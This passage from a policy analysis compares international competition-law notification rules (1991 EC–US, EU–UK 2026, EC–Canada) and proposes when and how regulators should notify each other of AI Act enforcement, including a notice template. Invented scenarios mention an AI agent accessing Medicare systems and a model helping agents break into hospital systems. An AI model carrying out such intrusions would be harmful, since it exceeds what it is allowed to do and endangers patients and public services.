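| A merger involves a company incorporated on the other side, or one that such a company controls | A European company buys an American developer |
| The authority believes that the other side required, encouraged or approved the conduct | A developer keeps a model from foreigners because the US government told it to |
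| A remedy would, in significant respects, require or prohibit conduct in the other side's territory | An order makes a Californian developer retrain a model that it offers worldwide |

The list carries over to AI fairly well, but it has gaps. Where a company is incorporated matters only in merger cases. Other cases depend on where the conduct took place, so an action against a Californian developer that ran a careless test from an office in Dublin could fall outside the list. Some other agreements cover such actions. The OECD's *Inventory of Co-operation Agreements* (2015) compares fifteen agreements between governments, four of which also list actions against the other side's companies in general.

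The 1991 list also omits evidence held abroad. The 1999 EC–Canada agreement, which Canada's Competition Bureau publishes, added it as a sixth situation, and the OECD counted six agreements with a similar provision. This may be the most useful addition for AI, because training records, model weights and the computers that run the model may all be in another country, even when the harm happened at home.

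The item on conduct that the other government required or approved matters more in AI than one might expect. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos for its evaluators while the US directive of June 2026 denied foreigners access, Anthropic could have answered that the US government forbade it to comply. It is less clear when a government has approved something. A government institute that tests a model before release doesn't normally approve it, though a developer under investigation may be tempted to suggest that it did. An AI agreement should therefore mention testing separately, since a government whose institute has examined a safeguard will want to know that another government considers it inadequate.

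Whether a remedy reaches abroad depends on how the developer complies. If an order is limited to the EU market, the developer can block the model for European users and leave it unchanged elsewhere, which requires little in California beyond some engineering work. But if the Commission orders the developer to retrain the model, everyone gets the changed version unless the company is willing to maintain a separate one for Europe.

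The list doesn't mention victims abroad. This omission makes more sense in competition law than when an AI agent has entered somebody's computers. In competition law, the country whose consumers are paying too much can usually open its own case, and Article III(3) separately obliges each side to pass on significant information that may warrant action by the other. If another authority had been investigating the access to Medicare while the Australian government didn't yet know about it, a trigger that covered victims abroad would have required that authority to tell Australia.

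Under Article II(5), an authority must also notify the other side when it intervenes in a public court case or regulatory proceeding and the issues may affect the other side's important interests. The European Commission intervened in three American civil trials in 2002 to protect statements that companies had made to it about cartels, according to its *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2003). A similar rule for AI would cover a regulator that filed a formal brief in a lawsuit over a developer's safety practices. Among US regulatory proceedings, however, Article II(5) covers only those before federal agencies, so it wouldn't cover a filing with a Californian agency. The EU–UK agreement has no equivalent.

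### What counts as an important interest

The 1991 agreement doesn't define important interests, but Article VI offers some guidance. A government can have such an interest without being officially involved in the conduct, though its earlier laws, decisions or policy statements would normally reflect it. The risk of harming these interests is generally lower during an investigation than when an authority prohibits or penalises conduct or imposes another remedy.

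A government's concerns about another government's enforcement action can extend beyond competition. In 1997, while the European Commission was reviewing Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, the US Departments of Defense and Justice told it that prohibiting the merger could harm important American defence interests, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)510* (1998). They also warned that selling off McDonnell Douglas's civil aircraft business could lead to American job losses. A government could raise the same two concerns about a frontier model that its armed forces use or that a large domestic company sells.

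In that case the US government stated its own interests. Under Article 3(1) of the EU–UK agreement, the acting authority must work out the other side's interests on its own, and the agreement gives no guidance on what those interests are. The article's threshold, "likely to affect", is higher than the "may affect" in the 1991 agreement. White & Case writes that each authority has discretion over when "its" important interests are engaged, but under the EU–UK text a British official judges what is important to the EU, and an EU official what is important to the UK.

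An official could judge this reasonably well for a government that has published its views. The EU's are in the AI Act, and the Trump administration has made its opposition to AI regulation plain. It is much harder to know whether another country's health ministry or intelligence agency depends on a particular model. Governments could solve part of this problem by giving each other short lists in advance of the models their public services rely on. The lists would have to be vague where security was involved and would go out of date quickly, but they would still be better than leaving officials to guess.

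### Five actions under the two tests

To see the difference, suppose that the AI Office is acting against a Californian developer over an unsafe test at the company's headquarters. Suppose also that the EU and the US have extended one of the two texts to AI law, and that its definition of enforcement covers all five actions below.

| Action by the AI Office | 1991 test | EU–UK test |
|---|---|---|
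| Routine request for information | Notify | Probably no notice |
| Model evaluation | Notify | Depends on the access demanded |
| Order to restrict the model | Notify | Notify if the effects reach beyond the EU; otherwise arguable |
| Fine | Notify | Arguable |
| Settlement with binding commitments | Notify | Arguable, and easy to overlook |

The 1991 column is so uniform because the unsafe test took place in California, which alone makes notice ordinarily appropriate. If a French developer had run the test in France, the list would apply only if a US authority had a related case, the US government had encouraged the conduct, or the remedy reached into the US. If the Commission restricted a French model that American hospitals relied on, an official would have to use the general wording of Article II(1) instead.

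The tests clearly give different results for a *request for information*. An official applying the EU–UK wording can conclude that a letter asking for documents is unlikely to affect another country's important interests, and the 1991 agreement's guidance on investigations would support that view. But the Commission's practice under the 1991 agreement was to notify such letters. The annex to the European Commission's second *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* of 2002 lists seven of the thirteen non-merger notifications to the US in 2001 simply as "request for information". Even the 1991 list is difficult to apply to some of the AI Office's August letters, though. They concerned missing summaries of training data, and it is hard to say that a company's failure to publish something happens "in" California.

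An *evaluation* can be light or very intrusive. If evaluators in Brussels question a model through the same interface as any customer, it is hard to see which American interest they affect. If they ask for the weights or a connection to the developer's own infrastructure, the US government would certainly want to know, and I doubt many officials applying the EU–UK test would decide against notifying it.

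An *order to restrict the model* should lead to a notice under both tests if it changes what people outside the EU can use. If the order applies only to the EU market, the result under the EU–UK test is unclear, because the AI Office could regard the developer's lost European sales as the company's problem rather than the US government's.

The same argument could be made about a fine, which takes money from a company without requiring it to do anything in particular. The list item on remedies wouldn't cover a fine either, so the 1991 test depends on where the conduct took place. However, Article VI treats the other side's interests as more at risk at the stage when an authority penalises conduct. A fine of 3% of a frontier developer's worldwide turnover could be large enough for the US government to take the same view.

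A settlement worries me more than a fine. It might bind a developer to add a new safeguard for every user in the world, which could affect a foreign hospital as much as an order would. But because the company has agreed to the change, it has less reason to complain to its own government, and an official may feel that something voluntary can't harm anyone's interests. The 1991 agreement avoids this problem by requiring advance notice of settlements.

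### How often the 1991 trigger produced a notice

For years the European Commission reported annually on the 1991 agreement, including the number of cases each side notified. The table combines its *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2002), which goes up to 2000, with its reports for the next two years. Mergers are in brackets.

| Year | Commission to US | US to Commission |
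|---|---|---|
| 1991 (from 23 September) | 5 (3) | 12 (9) |
| 1992 | 26 (11) | 40 (31) |
| 1993 | 44 (20) | 40 (20) |
| 1994 | 29 (18) | 35 (20) |
| 1995 | 42 (31) | 35 (18) |
| 1996 | 48 (35) | 38 (27) |
| 1997 | 42 (30) | 36 (20) |
| 1998 | 52 (43) | 46 (39) |
| 1999 | 70 (59) | 49 (39) |
| 2000 | 104 (85) | 58 (49) |
| 2001 | 84 (71) | 37 (25) |
| 2002 | 63 (56) | 44 (27) |

(For 1992 the report printed a US total of 20, but its own figures for the two American agencies add up to 40, as they do in earlier reports.)

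The figures in the table are counts of cases, and one case could produce many notifications. In the Boeing case, the Commission sent seven notifications and received six. The total number of notifications was therefore higher than the number of cases, but the reports don't give it.

Mergers account for most of the cases and nearly all of the growth up to 2000. They are a poor guide to AI enforcement because companies have to report large mergers, which authorities then review under a fixed procedure. An AI Act case is more like the non-merger cases, in which an authority suspects a company of breaking the law. There were close to 150 of these in each direction over the whole period, or about a dozen a year. The Commission's busiest year was 1993, with 24.

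The trigger worked badly for cartels. A secret price-fixing agreement with effects on both sides of the Atlantic is an obvious candidate for notice under the 1991 list. Yet the European Commission acknowledged in its *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2000) that in many cartel cases the two sides investigated one after the other, and that the second authority might learn of the first one's investigation only when it became public. The Commission blamed the rules on confidential information, which prevented the authorities from discussing the details. A good list therefore doesn't guarantee a notice if the case team is afraid of disclosing too much.

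### Avoidance and overload

An obvious objection to the EU–UK wording is that an authority can avoid the duty to notify. Under Article 3(1), as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, an authority that never considered the other side's interests has arguably not breached the duty, and one that considered but misjudged them has a defence. A list of situations that require notification at least lets the other side compare them with the public facts of a case.

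But the contrast is smaller than it looks. The text that the US Department of Justice publishes also depends on what an authority is aware of, and the word "ordinarily" allows exceptions. Officials who deal with each other every month also have a reason not to hide cases, since they will want to be notified in return. The more common problem may be that officials don't bother to send notices. Competition Policy International (2013) reported that notification mechanisms were widely available to competition agencies but that only a limited number used them. An official with a short list of situations that call for notice is more likely to remember to send one than an official who has to consider a foreign country's important interests.

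A broad trigger, by contrast, could produce so many notices that a receiving authority with a few staff could easily miss the important one. The AI Office's August letters went to more than 30 companies. If it had needed to send a separate notice for each American company among them, that round alone might have produced more notices than the Commission sent the US about non-merger cases in a typical year. Other governments would have needed notices too. In 2000, American authorities directly notified individual EU member states, including the United Kingdom (45 cases), Germany (30) and France (19).

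According to the OECD's inventory, concern about this burden explains why memoranda between agencies tend to treat notification less formally than agreements between governments do. The OECD (2019) later found that most of these memoranda contain only a general principle that the agencies will notify each other when important interests are affected. The EU–UK wording is closer to these memoranda than to other agreements between governments, thirteen of which combine the interests test with a list.

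The EC–Canada agreement has a neater way to limit the number of notices. An authority must notify the other side when it first asks someone for information in the other's territory. It doesn't have to do so for later requests to the same person in the same case, unless the other side asks for notice or new issues arise that affect its interests. An AI agreement could adopt this rule and also let a single notice cover all the companies that received the same letter. Because there are so few frontier developers, the number of notices would then probably stay manageable, at least until many more countries start enforcing AI laws.

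### A trigger for AI law

In 2015, the competition authorities of Australia and Japan agreed on a useful compromise. Each tries to notify the other of actions that it considers likely to affect the other's important interests, and the text lists which actions those are. The authorities still have to use judgement, but mostly about whether the facts of a case fit the list. The list includes any action that the authority knows to be against a company from the other country, which closes the gap that the 1991 agreement leaves outside mergers. The weakness is that an action outside the list needs no notice, however serious its effects, and people negotiating about AI in 2026 can't be confident of listing every action that matters.

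A workable AI trigger would therefore combine a list with the broader words of 1991. It would first name the steps: a request for information about a particular incident, an evaluation, the opening of proceedings, an order, a fine and a binding commitment. An authority would have to notify another government of any such step if at least one of these facts applied:

- the developer, or a company that controls it, is based in that country;
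- the authority is seeking evidence, model weights or access to computers there;
- the incident harmed a person or organisation there;
- a public body there has tested, approved or restricted the model or the safeguard in question;
- the step would change the model, or its availability, for users there;
- an authority there is known to have a case against the same developer.

A final clause would cover any other step that may affect the country's important interests.

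Under this wording, the list would not have required notice of the August letters, because they weren't about a particular incident. It would have required notice to the US of the October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies are based there. Australia would have been entitled to notice if the questions covered the access to Medicare, and the UK if its AI Security Institute had tested one of the models involved.

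The US would receive far more notices than it sent, because most of the developers are American and the US has no federal AI law to enforce. American negotiators might see that as a reason to accept, since they would get early warning of foreign action against their companies for little effort. European negotiators would probably ask for something in return, most naturally notice of US restrictions on who may use a model. The list of steps would then have to include export directives like the one of June 2026.

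## Choosing when to notify

An authority that has to notify another government of an enforcement action must still decide when to do so. It can give notice when it has only sent the developer a confidential letter, or wait until the developer has switched off the model. An early OECD recommendation on restrictive business practices asked governments to notify one another "if possible in advance", but later rules accept notice at a later stage.

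| Moment | What it could mean in an AI Act case | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first non-public step | The AI Office is about to send a confidential request for information | The early OECD recommendation |
| At the first step that touches the other country | The request goes to a developer based there | The EC–Canada rule on seeking information abroad; usually also the 1991 EC–US agreement |
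| At first publication | The Commission announces that it has opened proceedings | The EU–UK agreement |
| Before a formal charge | The Commission is preparing its preliminary findings | The 1991 agreement, as a latest date |
| Before a binding order | The Commission is drafting an order to restrict the model | The 1991 agreement, as a latest date |
| After the decision | The order is in force | No rule aims for this, but the EU–UK rule can lead to it |

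### The exact rules

Under Article 3(2) of the EU–UK agreement, as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, notification "shall take place promptly after the first publication of an investigative step". The agreement defines neither "promptly" nor "publication". The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2026) gives one example, a CMA merger investigation, in which the first publication would typically be the CMA's announcement on its website that it has launched Phase 1, the initial stage of the review.

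The rule would be harder to apply in an AI case than in a merger review. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not publicly identified the developers that received its August questions about safety and security. If the EU–UK rule covered AI law, officials could disagree about whether news of letters to unnamed developers counts as publishing a step. They could also disagree about whether the Commission published a step in December, when its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI agreement could settle both questions by defining publication as any public statement in which the authority names the developer.

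The 1991 agreement has separate rules for mergers (Article II(3)) and for all other cases (Article II(4)). The table follows the text published by the US Department of Justice.

| Case and stage | US authorities notify | The European Commission notifies |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, early | No later than when they ask the companies for additional information | When notice of the merger appears in the EU's Official Journal |
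| Merger, middle | When they decide to file a complaint against it | When it decides to initiate proceedings |
| Merger, late | Where possible, far enough before a consent decree for the other side's views to count | Far enough before its decision for the other side's views to count |
| Other cases, normally | When it becomes evident that the case is notifiable | The same |
| Other cases, at the latest | Far enough before a complaint or indictment, and before a consent decree | Far enough before a statement of objections, and before a decision or settlement |

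(A consent decree is a settlement that a US court approves, and a statement of objections is the Commission's formal list of charges. Coal and steel mergers had their own variant, under a treaty that has since expired.)

The timing of the Commission's first merger notice depends on publication, much as it does under the EU–UK rule. This works for mergers because companies start the process by filing the deal, and the Commission must then publish that they have filed. Developers make no similar filing with the AI Office after an unsafe test, so an AI case can go on for months without an announcement.

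Article II(4) suits such cases better. It requires notice early enough for the notifying authority to take the other side's views into account before it brings charges or takes a decision. But it sets no number of days, and only the notifying authority knows when it became "evident" that a case was notifiable. An outsider can check a publication date much more easily.

When the OECD replaced its earlier recommendations, it kept the "evident" test but added an exception. Authorities should notify at that point "to the extent possible without prejudicing an investigation or proceeding". The new recommendation isn't binding, but the exception would be useful in a binding text if authorities had to record their reasons for relying on it.

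The EU–UK agreement also requires only one notice, whereas the 1991 merger rules can require three in the same case. If the Commission announced that it had opened a case about missing paperwork and decided two months later to restrict the model, the UK might hear nothing more under Article 3 before the order. The Commission would still have a duty under Article 5 to consider the UK's interests "throughout all phases", but it would be doing so without having asked the UK what they were.

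### Reasons to notify early and reasons to wait

Comments from a foreign authority are most useful while officials are still deciding what to do. Once officials have drafted an order, cleared it with their lawyers and explained it to their political superiors, a comment has to be very persuasive to change anything. An authority that is notified early can suggest a narrower order, or one that gives users such as hospitals time to move to another model.

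Early notice can also preserve evidence. Logs of what an AI agent did may be stored in several countries, and companies often delete logs on a schedule. An authority that learns of the case in the first week can ask a developer or cloud provider on its territory to keep them. It can also warn public bodies that use the model. Australia could not do this during the twelve weeks before it learned of the access to Medicare.

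The usual argument for waiting is that an early notice could warn the company. This is a serious risk in a cartel case, where the authority may be planning a surprise inspection and the companies could destroy documents. The argument is much weaker in an AI Act case, because the developer receives any request for information and provides the access needed for an evaluation, so it knows about both from the start. Secrecy matters more when the authority is planning an urgent order and fears that the developer will release the model before the order arrives.

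Leaks are a more realistic worry, since each additional government notified means more people know about the case. Some of what they know could also move share prices. An official who learned early that the Commission was about to restrict a Google model, for example, would have to be kept from using the news to trade shares in Google's parent company. But a case can leak even when no foreign government has been notified, as apparently happened when Bloomberg reported the expected timing of proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

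Early notice also gives a hostile government more time to apply pressure. According to Bloomberg, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings could raise tensions further. An AI Office official might reasonably prefer to give Washington two weeks to object rather than two months. But OpenAI or Anthropic can call Washington on the day the Commission's letter arrives, so if the Commission stays silent, the US government may hear the company's version first. The OECD's recommendation leaves the notifying side "full freedom of ultimate decision", and an AI agreement could do the same.

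The AI Office's main obstacle to early notice is probably legal. A cautious official may treat even the existence of an unpublished request as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Without an arrangement under Article 78(5), waiting for publication is safest. The AI Office could avoid the wait by asking the developer, in the request itself, for a confidentiality waiver covering only the company's name, the subject and the date. A developer that expected to lobby its own government anyway would have little reason to refuse.

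The AI Office may also worry that the developer will later read its exchanges with a foreign authority. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the implementing act on evaluations and proceedings, mostly prevents this by excluding the Commission's correspondence from the developer's right to see the file. The Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

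### Informal contact usually comes first

Lawyers who handle EU and UK competition cases don't expect the authorities to wait until Article 3(2) requires them to notify each other. White & Case calls the first public step "a relatively late stage" and expects informal coordination before it. Freshfields' *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement* says authorities typically begin cooperating before the first published step. DLA Piper's *UK-EU Competition Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes, in discussing cartels, that the duty to notify begins only once enforcement is public.

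The notifications that Mayer Brown describes as "early warning" may come before the final decision, but the authorities already coordinate earlier than that. According to VBB's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026), the CMA and the Commission had often aligned their investigative timelines since Brexit without a formal framework. They issued their fining decisions in the end-of-life vehicle recycling cartel on the same day, which would have been very hard if each had waited for the other's announcements.

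At the signing in February, Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, described the agreement in terms closer to this practice than to the text. She said it would ensure that the two sides informed each other of the steps they "plan to take" in their most important cases, according to EFE's *La Unión Europea y Reino Unido firman su acuerdo de cooperación*. Article 3(2) does not require this, but it does not forbid an earlier call either, and Article 6 allows the authorities to share information whenever their own laws permit.

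A formal rule that allows late notice therefore does little harm between the CMA and the Commission, whose officials already know whom to call. It would do more harm if negotiators copied it into an agreement on AI, because the formal notice could well be some foreign regulators' first contact with the AI Office.

### An invented case, day by day

The following case is invented. The AI Office suspects that a developer ran an unsafe test in another country. On day 0 it sends the developer a confidential request for information. A newspaper reports the request on day 20, citing unnamed sources, and the AI Office declines to comment. On day 45 the Commission announces that it has opened proceedings, and on day 60 it orders the developer to restrict the model.

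Suppose the existing rules applied to AI law and each notice was sent on the day it was due. The place of the test makes it clear from the start that the case is notifiable.

| Rule | Day of notice | Days left before the order |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, here one week before the request | −7 | 67 |
| 1991 agreement, normal rule | 0 | 60 |
| OECD recommendation, if notice wouldn't prejudice the case | 0 | 60 |
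| EU–UK agreement | 45 | 15 |
| 1991 agreement, latest date, if two weeks are "far enough" | 46 | 14 |
| Notice after the decision | 60 | 0 |

The table has no separate row for the 1991 agreement's requirement to notify before a formal charge because the case contains no charge. The Commission needs preliminary findings only to impose a fine, not to restrict a model.

Under the EU–UK rule, the receiving authority gets no official notice until three quarters of the time between the request and the order has passed. That leaves 15 days, of which ten or eleven are working days. In that time the authority has to find out which public bodies use the model, ask them what they would lose, agree a position with its own ministries and send comments early enough for officials in Brussels to read them. This is feasible for a short objection, but much less so if the authority wants to test the model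 itself, given that ENISA needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos.

In this case, the latest date allowed under the 1991 agreement gives the receiving authority hardly more time than the EU–UK rule, but that time is more dependable. If the Commission had published nothing before the order, the receiving authority would have had no days under the EU–UK rule but still 14 under the 1991 agreement. The normal 1991 rule gives 60 days only if the facts are clear at the outset. If the AI Office learned only from the developer's reply on day 30 that the test had taken place abroad, the receiving authority would have 30 days.

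From day 20 the receiving authority knows what the newspaper has reported, which in principle gives it 40 days to prepare. But for the first 25 days it has no official confirmation, and it may hesitate to contact a hospital or a minister about an anonymous report. Article 3(2) doesn't oblige the AI Office to help, because a newspaper story isn't obviously the publication of an investigative step. A sensible addition would require the AI Office to confirm the basic facts privately within one working day of an accurate leak. This would do little harm, because most of the secrecy would already be lost.

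### When a model must be restricted within hours

The Commission can take interim measures against an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. The implementing act doesn't require any earlier announcement before it does so.

In a second invented case, the AI Office receives good evidence at 09:00 that a widely used model is helping its customers' AI agents break into hospital systems. At 15:00 the Commission orders the developer to stop offering the model in the EU. It publishes the order at 10:00 the next morning.

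Under Article 3(2), the duty to notify would begin at 10:00, 19 hours after the order and 25 hours after the AI Office received the evidence. Hospitals in the receiving country might use the same model and face the same danger throughout that time. The developer might also have withdrawn the model everywhere, because that was quicker than blocking it in Europe alone, without telling foreign users why a service had stopped.

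A rule that ties foreign notice to publication is especially unsuitable here because the authority may have a good reason to delay publishing. If a weakness in a model is easy to exploit, publishing the order before the developer has fixed it could show attackers where to look. The more dangerous the weakness, the longer the authority may want to wait, and Article 3(2) delays the foreign notice too. If the developer agrees by telephone to withdraw the model, there may be no order to publish and so no duty to notify anyone.

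The 1991 agreement does better, though it doesn't seem to have been written with an emergency like this in mind. Its normal rule would call for notice at about 09:00, when the danger and its reach became evident. But its deadline has no exception for urgent cases. The Commission would have to notify early enough to consider the other side's views before the 15:00 decision, which leaves at most six hours. An official could reach a counterpart by telephone in that time, but could hardly expect a considered answer from a government.

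An AI agreement should therefore separate the warning from the opportunity to comment. The notifying authority would send the warning before issuing the order if it could, and otherwise at the same time. The receiving authority could comment over the next few days, and its comments could influence how long the restriction lasted or whether hospitals received an exemption.

### A short alert followed by a full notice

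Article X of the 1991 agreement allows authorities to notify one another orally or by telephone, provided that they promptly confirm the notice in writing through diplomatic channels. The EU–UK agreement allows "simple means, such as email", unless the authorities agree on something more secure. Neither agreement sets a time limit in hours.

For urgent AI cases, the alert could give only the developer, the model, the measure, the time it takes effect and a telephone number. A full notice could follow within three working days. In the hospital case, the receiving authority would get the alert by 15:00, in time to warn its own hospitals that evening. The reasons and evidence would come after the AI Office had checked what it could lawfully disclose.

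The alert has to reach someone who is awake. When it is six in the evening in Brussels in December, it is four in the morning in Canberra. Each authority would need an official on call at night and at weekends, which is expensive for a regulator with a small AI team. A shared mailbox would be cheaper, but of little use if nobody read the alert until Monday. Smaller countries could ask an existing cybersecurity centre with a night shift to receive alerts for them, as long as it knew which regulator to call.

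Notifying quickly also makes mistakes more likely, especially because prima facie evidence suggests an infringement but doesn't prove it. If the AI Office had blamed the wrong model, a foreign authority could have told its hospitals to stop using a safe one before the correction arrived. The notifying authority should state in the alert how certain it is, and the official who sent it should have to send a correction as soon as the assessment changes.

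If alerts came too often, officials would learn to ignore them. Reserving alerts for measures that take effect within, say, 72 hours would keep the number low. Busy officials might also treat the alert as enough and never write the full notice. A fixed deadline for the full notice would help, as would a rule that lets the receiving authority ask for a missing notice without giving reasons.

The same division could make early notice easier in slow cases. In the 60-day example, the AI Office could have sent a few lines on day 0, with the developer's consent, and a full notice when it opened proceedings on day 45. The receiving authority would have had 60 days' warning, with full details for the last 15, and a leak of the first message would have revealed little beyond the existence of the request. The drawback is that every case would require a second message.

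## Writing a notice that can be evaluated

Even a timely notice is of little use if the receiving authority can't tell how the case might affect its own country. Article II(6) of the 1991 EC–US agreement (as published by the US Department of Justice) addresses this by requiring a notice to include "sufficient information to permit an initial evaluation" of any effects on the recipient's interests.

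*International Cooperation in Competition Law Enforcement* (1992), an early analysis in the Leiden Journal of International Law, remarked that the agreement defines the required content "rather vaguely". The criticism is fair, because the agreement names no facts that a notice must contain, and what is sufficient depends on what the recipient already knows, which the sender can only guess. Article VIII weakens the standard further by allowing either side to withhold information if its own law forbids disclosure or if disclosure would conflict with its important interests.

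Other parts of the agreement do give the sender some guidance. Article VI(3) lists six factors for the two sides to consider when their interests conflict. They include how much of the conduct took place in each territory, how the effects on each side compare, whether the action conflicts with the other side's laws or stated policies, and whether it would disturb the other side's own enforcement against the same people. A government that wants to object will probably argue from these factors, so it needs to know at least who the company is, where the conduct took place and what the sender may order.

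### What later agreements require

| Text | What a notice must contain |
|---|---|
| EC–US agreement, 1991 | Enough for an initial evaluation |
| US–Canada agreement, 1995 | Enough for an initial evaluation, the nature of the activities and the legal provisions; names and locations "where possible"; copies of any proposed settlement or order |
| EC–Canada agreement, 1999 | Enough for an initial evaluation, names and addresses, the nature of the activities and the legal provisions |
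| EC–Korea agreement, 2009 | Among other things, the names of the parties, the activities, the markets concerned and the legal provisions |
| OECD recommendation, 2014 | Enough for an initial evaluation, in writing |
| EU–UK agreement, 2026 | Nothing specified |

The two Canadian agreements are the best models because they keep the general standard and add a list. The list gives officials a place to begin, which the standard alone may not. The standard is still needed because an official could fill in every item on the list and leave the recipient unsure of the effects.

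The agreements differ on whether the sender must name the company. The EC–Canada text published by the Government of Canada always requires names, while the US–Canada agreement published by Competition Bureau Canada requires them only where possible. Omitting the name could protect a secret cartel investigation, but it would protect very little in an AI case because a description of the incident would usually identify the company anyway.

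The US–Canada agreement also requires copies of a proposed settlement or order, either with the notice or as soon as practicable afterwards. Copies would be especially valuable for AI, because the effect abroad can depend on whether an order applies to "users in the EU" or simply "users", a distinction that a summary could easily lose.

Article VII of the same agreement might even cover the FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires the FTC and its Canadian counterpart to inform each other, as soon as practicable, of deceptive marketing cases that affect consumers in the other country. On the US side, this includes any case under the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive practices. If the inquiry rests on that power and Canadian consumers are affected, the FTC may have to tell Canada about it, as far as its laws, enforcement policies and other important interests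 allow. But Article VII excludes these cases from the agreement's ordinary notification rules, including the list of what a notice must contain, so a very short message would probably be enough.

The EC–Korea agreement, which Lexaris reproduces, adds the markets that the activities relate to. For a frontier model, this could mean the countries and products in which people use it.

The most recent agreement, the EU–UK text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, is the least demanding. Article 3 does not specify what a notification must contain, and Article 6(5) lets each authority choose what it shares. An AI regulator notifying a counterpart it has never dealt with would need a form that sets out what to include.

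The requirements may be so modest partly because negotiators had a modest purpose in mind. A Commission memorandum on the Canadian agreement, reproduced by EU Monitor, explains that notification makes each authority aware of the other's activities so they can easily identify cases of common concern. A name and a subject are nearly enough for that, but a government that has to decide whether to object to an order needs considerably more.

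### The form in Article 79 of the AI Act

The AI Act already lists in detail what a notice should contain, but only for notices within the EU about AI systems such as recruitment software, not the models inside them. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the procedure for a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products already on sale, first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the problem extends beyond the authority's own country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. If the company doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or withdraw the system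 itself and notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay.

That second message must include "all available details", in particular:

- the information needed to identify the system;
- the system's origin and supply chain;
- the alleged non-compliance and the risk;
- the nature and duration of the national measures;
- the arguments of the company concerned.

The authority must also indicate whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements, a shortcoming in the technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50.

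The other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act, and the other authorities must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their own markets. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. For a notification received on 1 March, objections would be due by 1 June and the Commission's decision by 1 September. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the member state must withdraw it, according to ai-act-law.eu.

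The list is so long because silence has legal consequences for every member state, and each authority needs enough detail to decide whether to stay silent. The company's arguments are particularly useful because they may show a weakness that the notifying authority has played down. None of the competition agreements in the table expressly requires a notice to include them.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Article 79 unchanged but postpones the requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those requirements apply, national notices are likely to concern mainly prohibited practices and transparency.

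Article 79 gives national authorities powers over AI systems, so it doesn't govern general-purpose AI models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, explains that only the Commission enforces the rules on models. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about a model, it can ask the AI Office for that information. The office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, under a paragraph of Article 75 that the amendment left in place (Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*).

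The amendment also gives the AI Office, instead of national authorities, exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as systems for critical infrastructure. This would normally include a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model.

Before the AI Office restricts such a system on a national market, it must notify the authority responsible for that market that it intends to do so. This timing is better than in Article 79, where the notice follows the measure, but the new rule does not list what the notice must contain. By contrast, a national authority that asks the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement must name the company and itself, describe the facts and the provisions concerned, and give its reasons. If the AI Office takes up the case, it must report major developments to the national contact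 point without disclosing confidential information. So lawmakers thought that updates could be useful without confidential details, even between authorities inside the EU.

A notice to a foreign regulator shouldn't copy Article 79's phrase "all available details", because a regulator in Washington or Canberra isn't bound by the Act's confidentiality rules, as all recipients of an Article 79 notice are. The 1991 standard is a better starting point because it is based on what the recipient needs. The drafter can then take specific items from Article 79.

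### A template for AI cases

In this proposed template, the fields for the company, the conduct and the legal provisions come from the competition agreements. The fields for details of the model and the measures are adapted from Article 79.

| Field | What to write | What the recipient can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company and legal entity | The entity that received the letter, its country and its parent company | Whether it has a case against the same company |
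| Model name and version | The exact release, or "unreleased" | Whether its public bodies use the model or its AI institute has tested it |
| Where the model is offered | Countries, and any cloud services or products that include it | Whether anyone on its territory could lose access |
| Legal provisions | The articles, with a one-line explanation | Whether its own law covers similar conduct, so that it could help or open a case |
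| Alleged conduct | What happened, where and when, marked as an allegation, with the company's public answer | Whether to look for victims or preserve evidence at home |
| Stage | The latest formal step, and whether it is public | How soon it needs to respond |
| Measures considered | Type, geographical reach and duration | Whether to object or suggest a narrower measure |
| Expected effects in the recipient's territory | The sender's best estimate, and what it doesn't know | Which ministries and public services to consult |
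| Next dates | The next formal step and the last useful day for comments | Whether to ask for an urgent consultation |
| Contact person | Name, direct telephone number, email and working hours | Whether a call could settle its questions before it writes formally |
| Limits on use | Who may see the notice, and for what purpose | Whether it may warn a hospital or inform another regulator |

Officials will probably find the "expected effects" field hardest to fill in. The AI Office can't know which American hospitals have built a model into their software, but it should still state what it does know, such as that an order would require the developer to retrain the model. If nobody has checked for effects, leaving the field blank is better than writing "none", which the recipient might take as a finding that there are none. If the alleged conduct involves a dangerous capability, the notice should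 name the type of harm and leave out the method.

The notice also needs to identify the model version precisely, because developers often release several under nearly the same name. If the AI Office is concerned about the June version and a foreign institute has tested the September one, the institute's results may be of little use in the case.

The recipient needs dates in order to use its other rights. Under Article VII of the 1991 agreement, a government that asks for a consultation must say whether procedural time limits require the two sides to hurry, which it can't do without knowing the limits.

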